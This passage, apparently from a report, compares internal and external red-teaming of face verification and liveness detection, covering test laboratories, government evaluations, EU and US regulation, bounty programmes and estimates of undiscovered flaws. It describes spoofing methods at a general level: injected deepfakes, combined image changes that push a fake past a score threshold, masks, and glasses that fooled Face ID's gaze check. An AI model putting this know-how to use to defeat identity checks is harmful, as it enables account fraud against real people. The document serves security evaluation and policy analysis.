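Injection makes the problem worse because the file does not change between attempts. Sending the same deepfake through the same virtual camera 100 times mainly tests whether the server responds consistently.

Selective publication can also make a clean record look better than it is. FaceTec, Aware, Idemia and Oz Forensics all reported that BixeLab's attacks had failed. Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics’ biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud* reports that Oz Forensics announced zeros for both APCER and BPCER. Companies whose products do badly have no reason to announce it, and the international draft lets the maker keep the report private. A product that lets in 2% of attacks has a 38% chance of stopping all 48 attacks in a test, if the attempts are independent. If its maker could have the unchanged product tested three times, the chance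 of at least one clean result would be 76%. A buyer should ask how many times the product has been tested.

### BixeLab's wider red-team method

BixeLab also sells a less standardised service called Level R. At a 2021 workshop, described in Biometric Update's *‘Red Teaming’ approach to biometric spoof attack detection testing discussed by BixeLab*, BixeLab staff said that the ISO method sometimes needs changing to test a product effectively. Level R also covers more elaborate fakes, poor picture quality, matching accuracy and weaknesses in the steps around the face check, and can extend to forged identity documents.

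The workshop showed that two attacks that fail separately may succeed together. In BixeLab's example, changing only a picture's exposure or only its shape did not work, but changing both could fool a system. The laboratory left the demonstration out of the public recording for security reasons, and Biometric Update gives no success rates, so it is unclear how many products had this weakness.

The finding is believable because many defences depend on thresholds. Suppose a liveness detector combines several signs of a fake into a liveness score and rejects anything below 0.5. One change to a fake raises its score from 0.3 to 0.45, and another raises it from 0.3 to 0.4, so each fails on its own. If the effects add, making both changes raises the score to 0.55 and the fake gets in.

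A laboratory that tests each attack type separately will miss weaknesses that appear only when attacks are combined, and testing every combination would be very expensive. Ten attack types form 45 pairs, so making 150 attempts at each pair would take 6,750 attempts, without testing any combinations of three or more. Red-teamers instead pick the combinations that seem likely to work. They can find weaknesses that a fixed test would miss, but their results are hard to compare between products because another team might have chosen different combinations.

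BixeLab's staff also said that apparently small details, such as the paper used in a mask or how someone holds it, can make a major difference, and that they had found the surroundings had a substantial effect. BixeLab was promoting a service that covers these things, so it had an interest in saying this. But Howard and colleagues also found that lighting mattered a great deal, at least for genuine users.

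### The US government's tests

The great advantage of government tests over a certificate is that they can show how products compare. The US Department of Homeland Security tests remote identity checks under the name RIVR, and its liveness results have differed sharply between products. Paravision announced that its system was the only passive one to meet every threshold in 2025, which would mean that every other passive entrant missed at least one.

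The department also tests software that checks identity documents. According to Singal (2026), in *Inside DHS's RIVR*, it uses genuine and counterfeit documents and smartphone pictures, and measures the error rates independently. This is useful for face verification because even a perfect matcher cannot stop someone who, like Jake Moore, supplies a doctored document and a false video with matching faces. A government is also well placed to run such a test, since a private red team might get into legal trouble for making convincing counterfeit driving licences.

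In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security extended its tests to deepfakes and AI-generated documents, as Kimery (2026) reported in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*. The value of the deepfake tests will depend on whether the testers inject the false video, as iProov's team did, or only play it on a screen in front of a phone.

NIST has evaluated liveness software by running companies' algorithms on pictures of attacks, which ranged from wearing a medical mask to holding up a photo of someone else. Mei Ngan, a face recognition researcher at NIST, writes in *Facing the Facts to Keep Our Biometrics Secure* that some algorithms worked well, but none detected every attack.

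The tests are not equivalent to those behind the zeros that companies announce, although this finding looks much worse. NIST's attacks included ways of hiding one's face, and an algorithm that accepts a person in a medical mask as live does not by itself let that person into someone else's account, because the matcher would still have to take the wearer for the victim. NIST also tested software on pictures, so a product that relies on a depth sensor or checks the phone for tampering could not use those defences. The finding mainly shows that a perfect score against a varied set of attacks is rare when the company does not choose which results to publish.

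### Compared with internal tests

An internal red team can hide its samples from the developers, but secrecy is harder to maintain because the team works for the same company and often helps with the repair. An outside laboratory can keep its samples secret until the test is over. After a failure, though, the maker needs to know what went wrong, so the laboratory should use new samples for the retest. A government tester can withhold its pictures altogether, but if companies can submit new versions repeatedly, they can still learn a little about the test's contents from each score.

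Internal results are almost useless for comparing suppliers, since every company attacks its own product with its own masks. Laboratory results are better for this purpose, but less reliable than they seem. ISO/IEC caution that error rates for liveness detection may not be comparable between similar tests, and that another laboratory may not be able to reproduce them.

The names of the levels do not help buyers compare products. Biometric Update's *Unissey upgrades biometric IAD certification from CLR Labs to high level* describes a certificate at the highest of the European specification's three levels. iProov (2026) chose a different laboratory, Ingenium, whose own Level 4 is stricter. In Biometric Update's sponsored article *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*, the sales director of the American laboratory iBeta said that many people treat Level 3 for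 presentation attacks as "the new Level 2". A buyer comparing two products would do better to have one laboratory run the same attacks on both.

Mitek's team attacks its models after every major update. An outside laboratory could hardly test that often, because each test takes 25 person-days. A company that released a new version each month would need 300 person-days of testing a year, and most would not pay for it. Most certificates therefore probably apply to a version that customers no longer use.

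An internal team can have the model's parameters, the source code and the scores for every attempt. Laboratories get some of this if the maker agrees. BixeLab's work for FaceTec, for example, included a code review. NIST's evaluation ran many companies' algorithms on the same pictures rather than examining each one in depth. If a laboratory reports only "blocked", the maker can't tell whether the product stopped the attack easily or only narrowly.

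The internal team can also keep a certificate useful for longer. If the laboratory supplies its list of attacks with the report, the team can repeat them on each new version and record any change in the scores. A buyer could then ask for both the laboratory's report on the old version and the company's results for the same attacks on the current version.

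## Laws and regulators: when a company may test itself

The law often leaves the testing of face verification products to companies' own staff, though a bank can ask its supplier for a laboratory's report. The European Union has one set of rules for financial firms and another for the makers of certain biometric systems, and both allow self-testing under some conditions. American law is less specific, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, has brought a case against a company for making claims that the FTC said it could not support. In Hong Kong, banks have tried out deepfake detection under the banking regulator's supervision.

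### Who may attack a European bank

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the security of financial firms' computer systems. Article 24 requires all but the smallest firms to test every system that supports a critical or important function at least once a year. A firm's own staff may run the tests if they have enough resources and no conflicts of interest.

Articles 26 and 27 require selected firms to run a tougher exercise, the threat-led penetration test, in which a red team imitates real attackers and targets live systems. A firm must run one at least every three years, unless its supervisory authority changes the interval. It may use its own employees as testers if the authority approves, is satisfied that they have enough resources, and verifies that the firm has dealt with conflicts of interest. An outside company must still supply the intelligence about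 likely attackers.

The European Commission sets out the detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm, or for a technology company in the same group, for the previous 12 months. The 12-month requirement is presumably meant to stop firms from counting short-term hires as internal staff. A team that mixes insiders and outsiders counts as internal.

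A firm that uses internal testers must hire external ones for every third test, according to FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator. A firm that tests once every three years might therefore have a fully external test only once in nine years. Apple had to fix Face ID's vulnerability to artificial faces three times in its first six years.

Banks that EU law classifies as "significant", broadly the largest ones, may use only external testers. The European Central Bank supervises these banks directly. The option to test internally therefore matters more to large insurers, some exchanges, payment companies that handle over €150 billion a year, and important banks that the central bank does not supervise directly.

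### When the test includes the face login

A bank's face login falls within a threat-led test if it supports a critical or important function that the bank has put in scope with the authority's approval. A function is critical or important, roughly, if its failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. Payments would probably qualify at a retail bank, and so would the face check that authorises them. This holds even if a supplier runs the check, because DORA also covers the systems behind outsourced functions.

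This could close the gap between a supplier's tests and its customer's, because a red team attacking the live service would test the face recognition kit and the bank's app together.

The red team might never attack the face login, even if it is in scope. The team tries to reach agreed targets inside the bank's systems, and if a fraudulent email to an employee gets it there, it doesn't need a deepfake. The bank chooses at least three attack scenarios from those that the intelligence company proposes. The face login is certain to be tested only if one of the chosen scenarios depends on getting past it.

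The testers may also lack the right skills. An external team needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The European Commission lists the knowledge they need, including software exploits, physical break-ins and manipulating staff, but does not mention biometrics or machine learning. Such a team might be much better at finding something like the hidden mode in Alipay's face check than at making a mask that fools face recognition.

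A face recognition supplier's own red team would not normally count as the bank's internal testers. But if the supplier belongs to the same group as the bank, its employees do count. They could then be testing a product their own employer sells, so the authority would need to examine the conflict of interest closely.

### Cost and secrecy

The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. If the minimum team of three worked full time, it would work 180 person-days, about seven times the 25 that the draft international standard for injection attacks sets for its middle level. Preparation and reporting take additional time. A firm with a permanent red team avoids most of the fees and doesn't have to give outsiders access to sensitive information. The European Commission lists such access among the risks a firm must assess.

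The blue team must not know about the test until the attack phase ends, which is harder to arrange when the attackers are insiders who normally work nearby. Within ten weeks of the end of that phase, the two sides replay the attack together and hold a purple-team exercise.

The firm then gives the authority a summary of the findings and a repair plan, including the root cause of each weakness. Requiring the root cause is useful, given that researchers got past WeChat's first repair. But under DORA, the firm itself confirms that a repair works, so insiders may be the only people who test it, even when outsiders found the flaw.

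The authority attests that the test followed the rules, which does not mean that the bank stopped the attack. The testers may not disclose the results without permission, so another bank can't use them to choose a supplier. The exercise is therefore closer to a commissioned test than to an independent audit, even when the testers are external. However, the authority approves the scope, which makes it harder for the bank to leave out an embarrassing system.

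DORA allows firms that share a supplier to arrange one pooled test if separate tests might harm the supplier's customers outside the financial sector or expose their data. The supplier hires an external tester, and one of the firms directs the work. For a face recognition company with dozens of client banks, one thorough test could be much better value than dozens of shallow ones. But all the banks would depend on the same testers, who might miss something.

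### When a maker may assess its own system

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the maker of a system as well as its users. It classes biometric systems as high-risk if they identify people remotely, sort people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnic origin, or infer emotions. The maker must show that such a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

The European Commission's *Article 43* gives two ways to carry out the assessment. In the first, called internal control, the maker assesses itself. In the second, the maker goes to a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has designated to do the assessment.

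A maker of biometric systems may assess its own system (internal control) only if it has applied the official European standards in full, or common specifications that the Commission can issue instead. If neither exists, or the maker has applied only part of a standard, it must use a notified body. For systems meant for the police, immigration authorities or EU institutions, a public authority acts as the notified body. But a maker that has fully applied the standards may still use internal control for a police system.

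Internal control does not require a red-team attack. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the maker verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documents against the Act's requirements, and checks its design and development process. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines similar material. It can also run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the maker's. An internal red team's results could be important evidence under either procedure, but an outsider is more likely to question gaps in the testing, such as the use of only three kinds of mask.

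The main argument for internal control is speed. A maker needs a new assessment after any substantial modification, and a company that retrains its model every month could spend much of the year waiting for a notified body if each retraining counted as one. The Act partly addresses this for systems that continue to learn after release, by exempting changes that the maker planned and documented in advance. Some unplanned repairs to liveness detection will probably count as substantial, and others won't.

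The official standards are late, however. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to biometric systems and the other uses on the same list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that certain EU safety laws already cover.

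If there are still no standards or common specifications in December 2027, a notified body will have to assess every new remote identification system. The delay would lead to more outside assessments, but they would be harder to compare because each notified body would have to decide for itself what counts as adequate resistance to attack.

Many existing products will be exempt from both procedures for a while. The rules will cover a system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This gives some makers a reason to release a product early and then avoid major changes, even those the blue team recommends.

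### Why the AI Act leaves out most face verification

Phone unlocking and bank logins need neither procedure, because the high-risk list excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be (Springlex, *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*, 2024). The 2026 amendments kept this exclusion and added a list of the kinds of biometric system for which a notified body can apply to be designated. Verification is not on that list.

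The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives examples that help to locate the boundary:

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone | No | It confirms a claimed identity |
| Logging in to a bank account | No | It confirms a claimed identity |
| Checking visitors against a blacklist at a stadium gate | No | Visitors step up to the camera |
| Searching stadium footage for offenders after an incident | Yes | The search needs no involvement from the visitors |

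Some face identification, such as that at the stadium gate, is also outside the category. The Commission's wider guidelines on what counts as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, so some of these boundaries could change.

The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion by comparing the effects on people's rights. Remote identification can process the faces of many people without their involvement, while verification usually concerns one person who has chosen to use it. The distinction makes sense as a response to surveillance, but it has little to do with how easily an impostor could get in. A bank login that can be fooled by a printed photo could cost customers their savings and still not be high-risk under the Act.

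In Europe, a bank's size is more likely than any feature of its face recognition to make an outside test of its face login compulsory. If a small bank and a large one bought the same product, only the large one might have to let an external red team attack it.

### IntelliVision's claim about photos and videos

IntelliVision, a California company whose face recognition software is used in home security systems, told customers that photos and videos could not fool its anti-spoofing technology. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company did not have adequate evidence for this claim.

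The FTC also disputed IntelliVision's advertising. The company advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, no racial or gender bias, and training on millions of images from across the world, according to Ensor (2024) in *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies*, a guidance post on the FTC's website. The FTC said the company had used pictures of only about 100,000 people and generated variants of those pictures. IntelliVision's software was not among the 100 most accurate in NIST's tests, according to Mondaq's *Face Value*, a legal summary of the case.

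The FTC only had to allege that IntelliVision had made a factual claim without proper support. It did not have to show that anyone had fooled the software. This keeps regulation cheap for the agency, which needs no masks or laboratory of its own, and leaves the company that wants to advertise to pay for testing.

No realistic amount of testing could have supported IntelliVision's claim, because even thousands of failed attacks cannot prove a success rate of zero. The company could have defended a narrower claim that gave the number of attempts with each type of photo and screen and the APCER for each.

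The FTC's order against IntelliVision, made final in January 2025, bars the company from misrepresenting how accurate its software is, how it performs on different groups of people, and how well it detects spoofing. Before making claims about its software, the company must have "competent and reliable testing" and document the tests, according to Mondaq. The order lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025). A violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $51,744, as Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision* notes.

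The order apparently does not require outside testers, so a careful internal red team that logged every attempt could provide the evidence. This would suit a company that wants to keep its weaknesses confidential and test each new version quickly, but buyers still could not compare one company's figures with another's.

The order binds only IntelliVision, and because the company settled, no court ruled on the allegations. Other companies can still learn from the case that they should have test results before they advertise. Less helpfully, the case could also encourage them to advertise nothing specific, since that is the easiest way to prevent a red team's log of successful attacks from being used as evidence against an ambitious advertisement.

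### Hong Kong's sandbox

Hong Kong's bank regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), and Cyberport, a government-owned technology park, run a sandbox where banks can develop and test AI with technology companies. HKMA's *E-Banking Security ABCD* (2025), a circular to banks, added deepfake detection to the online banking security guidance with immediate effect. It singled out attacks on the systems banks use to verify customers' identities and presented the sandbox as part of the response.

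The first group of trials ended in October 2025, when HKMA (2025) sent all banks a report on the lessons, including how to evaluate an AI system's output and monitor it after launch. For the second group, HKMA (2025) planned to bring technology companies, digital banks, and small and medium-sized banks together for a workshop on deepfake attacks. *Hong Kong bolsters AI risk controls in finance* (Li, 2025) reports that 20 banks and 14 technology companies joined this group.

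*Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox* (Liang, 2026) reports that Ping An achieved over 96% accuracy and that HSBC tested its defences against fraud. Ping An's technology business, OneConnect, separately advertises a 99% success rate against deepfakes, according to Fintech News Hong Kong. The two figures may measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the product did worse under supervision.

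"Accuracy" is also unhelpful here. If a test used equal numbers of deepfakes and genuine customers, 96% accuracy could mean that the detector got 4% of each wrong, that it missed 8% of the deepfakes and rejected no customers, or that it caught every deepfake and rejected 8% of customers. A bank would want to know which, and could tell from separate figures for APCER and BPCER.

The sandbox falls between internal and external testing. The banks and their suppliers test their own systems, which keeps the work fairly quick and confidential, but a regulator follows the trials and can pass on what one bank learns to the others. This particularly helps small banks that cannot afford a red team. However, the HKMA also wants banks to adopt AI faster, so it may be reluctant to publicise a trial that goes badly.

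There seems to be no public ranking of the detectors in the sandbox. The HKMA could produce one fairly cheaply, since the participants are already working with it. It could run a secret collection of deepfakes and genuine videos through every detector and publish the error rates for each. The suppliers would lose some confidentiality, but the banks could compare the products on the same attacks.

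## What insiders and outsiders each find

The testers in these cases had different targets, different access and different reasons for testing. The table puts them side by side.

| Tester | Access | Target | What the tester found | What became public | Tester's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitek's Purple Team | The company's own models | Mitek's face, voice and document checks | Not public | Methods, no results | Works for the maker |
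| Apple's engineers | Everything | Face ID before launch | Not public | A picture of some masks | Work for the maker |
| WIRED | A finished phone | Face ID | No way in | A full account | A good story |
| Bkav | A finished phone | Face ID | Masks that unlocked it | Videos and answers to questions | Publicity for a security company that makes phones |
| Tencent's Xuanwu Lab | A finished phone | Face ID's gaze check | Glasses that passed it | A paper | Professional reputation |
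| Ant Group's Tianji Lab | Ant's software, other makers' phones | ZOLOZ, Android phones | Not public | Number of tests | Ant sells ZOLOZ and compensates fraud victims |
| Kneron | Terminals in shops | Alipay and WeChat payments | A mask that passed | Press accounts | Sells competing technology |
| iProov's red team | An ordinary phone | An unnamed financial app | A live face swap that passed | An entry in MITRE's catalogue | Sells competing technology |
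| Fudan University's team | Finished apps on altered phones | Payment and other apps | Servers that trusted the phone | A paper, after repairs | Academic credit |
| Chinese University of Hong Kong | Software kits | 18 face verification kits | Flaws in 11 | A talk and a paper | Academic credit |
| Advai | Not disclosed | A client's face verification system | Features that attackers could exploit | A summary without success rates | The client's fee |
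| MITRE's red team | A customer account | A face identification service | A physical pattern that caused false matches | A catalogue entry without success rates | Non-profit research |
| BixeLab | Not disclosed | Idemia's WebCapture | No way in | The maker's announcement | Sells testing to makers |
| US Department of Homeland Security | Products that makers submitted | Commercial liveness detection | Large differences between products | Mostly anonymous results | Reliable identity checks |
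| FaceTec's bounty hunters | The released product | FaceTec's liveness detection | Two altered videos that passed | The company's summary | $30,000 each |
| Criminals in Shanghai and Hangzhou | An ordinary user's access | Tax and shopping platforms | Prepared videos that passed | Legal and press accounts | Money |

Outsiders made nearly all the successful attacks in the table, but this doesn't show that they are better at finding flaws, because none of the makers' own teams published what they found in their products.

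### The nearest thing to a fair comparison

No published experiment seems to have fairly compared internal and outside teams testing a face recognition system. A fair comparison would give both teams the same version of the product and the same amount of time, and keep each from learning what the other found.

Insiders, laboratories and the public have all attacked FaceTec's liveness detection. The laboratory iBeta made about 1,500 attacks with photos and videos in August 2018 and 1,800 with masks and dolls in February 2019, and none succeeded, according to FaceTec (2025). FaceTec's internal red team also attacked the product in those years. In October 2019, the company offered a reward to anyone who could fool the system, and within nine months it had paid two people. Both had used video, which is in the cheapest class of attack and the class iBeta tested first.

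iBeta's clean result is not surprising. By the time of its 2020 interview with the trade publication FindBiometrics, FaceTec had blocked more than 37,000 attempts by the public. If every attempt had a 2 in 37,000 chance of success, 1,500 laboratory attempts would have had only about an 8% chance of including even one success.

This is not a controlled comparison. FaceTec released new versions during the period, and the internal team's findings are secret. About 10,000 people eventually joined the bounty programme, including professors, competitors and government agencies, according to Biometric Update's *FaceTec triples scope and payout in Spoof Bounty*. They may have succeeded because there were so many of them, rather than because they were outsiders.

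Odin, a programme run by the American intelligence research agency IARPA, could have produced better evidence. IARPA planned one part to build detectors and a separate part to attack them, but it planned to classify the attackers' part because flaws in government systems may be secret. The public record therefore comes mostly from the builders. For example, USC Viterbi's *Sensors and Sensibility* (2020) reports that the university's face system made no mistakes in three weeks of outside testing.

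### Evidence from web browsers

Better data exist for web browsers because some browser makers keep public records of security flaws. Most of these flaws are programming errors, so findings about them probably apply better to the apps and servers around a face model than to attacks that use masks.

In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) analysed 25,358 reports about Chromium, the software behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 about Firefox. Staff filed 52% of the Chromium reports and 70% of the Firefox ones. In Chromium, staff most often reported code that reaches outside its allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory the program has already released. In Firefox, both groups most often reported the first kind of error, but they tended to find flaws in different parts of the browser.

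Outsiders and staff reported different flaws partly because they tended to examine different versions of the software. About 79% of outsiders' Chromium reports concerned versions released to the public, compared with 50% of the staff's. But when Atefi and colleagues examined only released versions, the two groups' reports still differed significantly in the type of error and the part of the browser affected. This suggests that a company benefits from having both groups, although the staff might have found the outsiders' flaws with more time.

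### Where insiders have the advantage

Insiders' access and speed matter for face recognition because an internal team can compute attacks against the real model and test a repair the same day.

Recent figures from Firefox suggest that insiders can have a large advantage even when outsiders can read the code. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 423 security bug fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders had reported 41 of the bugs, and staff found the other 382, mostly with AI models.

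Firefox's code is public, so access to it can't explain the difference. Mozilla could build its AI search on top of an existing testing system and adjust it with the engineers who handled the bugs. More than 100 people contributed code. Outsiders also helped start the work, since Mozilla built the search after fixing a first batch of bugs sent by the AI company Anthropic.

Outsiders are also more likely to misunderstand what they find. Anthropic acknowledged that it might wrongly identify a bug in another organisation's code because it had missed something about that code. Face recognition companies usually keep their models and server code secret, so their staff probably have a larger advantage over outsiders than Mozilla's staff do.

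### Why insiders miss things

Insiders may share assumptions about how an attacker will behave. Daniel Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 software testers and outside hackers. The two groups used similar processes but got different results, mostly because the breadth of their experience differed, according to Swiss Cyber Storm's *Daniel Votipka*. *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning* (2021) reports that the study also found that varied experience improved the overall result. A company with five mask specialists might therefore gain more from hiring someone who takes apart phone apps than from hiring another mask specialist.

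This explanation fits some of the face recognition cases, such as the glasses that got past Face ID's gaze check. But Apple's engineers may have known about the weakness and accepted it, so the case does not prove they overlooked it.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI red teams concentrate on individual models and neglect the larger systems around them. It proposes that red teams question a project at seven stages, from the decision to build it to its retirement. The paper is mainly about generative AI and does not test the proposal, but the flaws in payment apps illustrate the problem well. Someone reviewing Alipay's design could have asked whether a phone should be able to choose an easier liveness check.

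Outsiders can have a narrow scope too. A laboratory has to follow its standard, and a maker often decides what a hired specialist may attack.

Managers probably have more influence over what happens to a finding than over whether the team makes it. At Mitek, for example, managers can weigh the team's findings against a launch date or a customer's demands. No public account of these teams describes a manager suppressing a flaw, though a company that did this would have little reason to disclose it.

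Companies control what they publish, which also distorts comparisons between insiders and outsiders. Mozilla groups bugs found by its staff under shared public identifiers, and in one release three identifiers covered 316 bugs. According to Mozilla, some browser makers issue no identifiers for bugs their own staff find. Counting identifiers would therefore greatly overstate the share of bugs found by outsiders. Apple's security notices may similarly overstate outsiders' share of the flaws found in Face ID.

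Training against the company's own red team can also hide weaknesses, because the model may overfit to that team's attacks. FaceTec had trained its model on its own team's attacks before the two bounty hunters beat it. The company told FindBiometrics that it then adjusted its decision thresholds, but later told Biometric Update that it had retrained its models, and it may have done both. Stricter thresholds could have rejected more genuine users, and retraining could have taught the models to recognise little more than the bounty hunters' two videos.

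Mitek advertises a detection rate of over 95% for selfies made with the most popular deepfake generators, at a BPCER of 1.5%. It updates its models using fakes from its own laboratory. If the laboratory uses the same generators, the detection rate could be much lower for a new generator. Firc and colleagues note that detectors that rely on visual flaws catch older face-swapping tools but perform poorly on newer ones. Mitek's success against unseen attacks in the LivDet-Face competition is some evidence that its models generalise, but the competition tested prints, replays and masks, so it provides little evidence about injected deepfakes.

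### Why outsiders miss things

Many outsiders see only a product's final answer. *Seeing is Living?* (2022) tested commercial liveness services through the interfaces that customers use. A few services did not return the video frame they had tested, so the study used randomly chosen frames to estimate how often the faces would match. An employee of the service could have looked up the frame and its score.

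Outside tests also tend to be short. In 2025, the security company Praetorian spent 200 hours trying to make FaceTec's software accept a false face, and had three weeks to look for encryption flaws in it. Biometric Update reports that Praetorian found only one minor "informational issue". That is a good result for FaceTec, but 200 hours is only 25 working days for one person, and criminals can keep trying for longer.

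Money affects which attacks outsiders try. According to FaceTec's 2023 report, about 88,000 of the 110,000 attacks in its bounty programme used photos, videos or flat masks, and only about 1,000 used the most elaborate masks. FaceTec offered $30,000 for beating the software with a photo and $40,000 for beating it with a Hollywood-quality mask. Someone who had to buy the mask first would have had little reason to try. The lack of successful mask attacks is therefore less reassuring than the total number of attempts suggests.

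Bounty hunters may also neglect the flaws that attackers prefer. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component in which outsiders seldom reported flaws, according to Atefi and colleagues. This is weak evidence, since the study identified only 18 exploited flaws in Firefox and 37 in Chromium. Exploited flaws did not differ significantly from other flaws in the type of programming error in either browser.

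Companies' publicity makes the outside evidence look better than it is. In one US government test, 21 systems took part under code names, so companies that did badly could stay anonymous. ID R&D's *IDLive® Face* identifies the company's product as "PAD-P9" and advertises the results. According to Biometric Update, Idemia announced its lead in a test before the government had published the results.

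Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that, in a later round, products differed widely and liveness detection performed far worse than matching. The government plans to name participants in its next round, according to Singal's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (2026).

Even a good finding may not reach everyone who needs it. Majumdar and colleagues draw on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues about general-purpose AI, to recommend standard forms for reporting flaws, clear rules for testers and legal protection for those who act in good faith. They also want coordination centres to send each report to every company it might affect. This would suit face verification kits, because many apps share them. The Fudan team got some of this coordination through China's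 vulnerability database.

### Estimating what both teams missed

When two teams test the same product independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Biologists use this method to count animals, such as the frogs in a pond. They catch some frogs, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. The share of marked frogs in the second group should be roughly the same as in the whole pond. Geer (2015) suggests using the method for security flaws in *The Undiscovered*.

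Suppose insiders find 40 flaws in a face verification product, outsiders find 15, and 5 are common to both. The insiders found a third of the outsiders' flaws. If the outsiders' 15 are a fair sample, the insiders' 40 are about a third of all the flaws:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 15 / 5 = 120

Here *N* is the estimated total number of flaws, *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers each team found, and *m* is the number both found. The teams found 50 different flaws between them (40 + 15 − 5), which leaves about 70 of the estimated 120 unseen.

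The estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. With four flaws in common it would be 150, and with six it would be 100. Geer recommends a version that works better for small numbers:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 41 × 16 / 6 − 1 ≈ 108

This would leave about 58 unseen.

Both formulas assume that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes it seem that they have found a larger share of the flaws than they really have. The invented product below has 20 easy flaws and 240 hard ones, but the teams' totals are the same as before.

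| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 20 | 240 | 260 |
| Insiders find | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Outsiders find | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Both find | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Estimate | 16 × 5 / 4 = 20 | 24 × 10 / 1 = 240 | 40 × 15 / 5 = 120 |

The combined estimate is less than half the true number of flaws. It implies that 70 remain unseen, when 210 do. Estimating the easy and hard flaws separately gives the right answer, but the estimate for hard flaws depends on one flaw that both groups found. Without that overlap, there would be no estimate for hard flaws.

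Browser data suggest this problem is realistic. Atefi and colleagues found that when a second person reported the same flaw, they often did so within days of the first report, while other flaws could stay hidden for a long time. Mozilla's AI search found bugs 15 and 20 years old that both staff and outsiders had missed, so the overlap between their earlier reports would have given little sign that these bugs existed.

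The estimate can also be too high. If insiders mostly test masks and outsiders mostly test the app, they will have few findings in common even if each has found nearly everything in its own area. The same happens when nobody notices that two reports describe one flaw. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar problem in ecology, where errors in genetic samples create "ghost" animals that are never caught again. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method for automated crash tests, partly because it is hard to tell whether two crashes have the same cause. In face recognition, a silicone mask and a latex mask might exploit the same weakness or two different ones. The teams would need to agree on how to count such cases before comparing their lists.

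If the blue team fixes the 40 flaws the insiders found before the outsiders start, the outsiders cannot find any of them. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes leaving the first team's findings unfixed while a second team tests. A company could do this safely by giving the second team a separate copy of the product while it repairs the version its customers use. Geer suggests using three or more independent teams.

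A company with only one team can use a different method, which Geer also describes. The team searches for a fixed time, the company repairs what it finds, and the team searches again for equally long. If each search finds the same share of the remaining flaws, the original total is:

N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

For example, if the team finds 40 flaws in the first month and 30 in the second, the estimate is 1,600 / 10 = 160 flaws in total, of which 90 remain. This estimate also tends to be too low, because the team finds the easy flaws first and the monthly count falls quickly. New flaws introduced by the repairs would raise the estimate.

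*Vulnerability Forecasting* also describes the option of planting flaws and counting how many the testers find. If a red team found 12 of 20 planted flaws, its detection rate for flaws of that kind would be about 60%. An outsider should choose the flaws, since a colleague would probably plant the kinds that the team already looks for.
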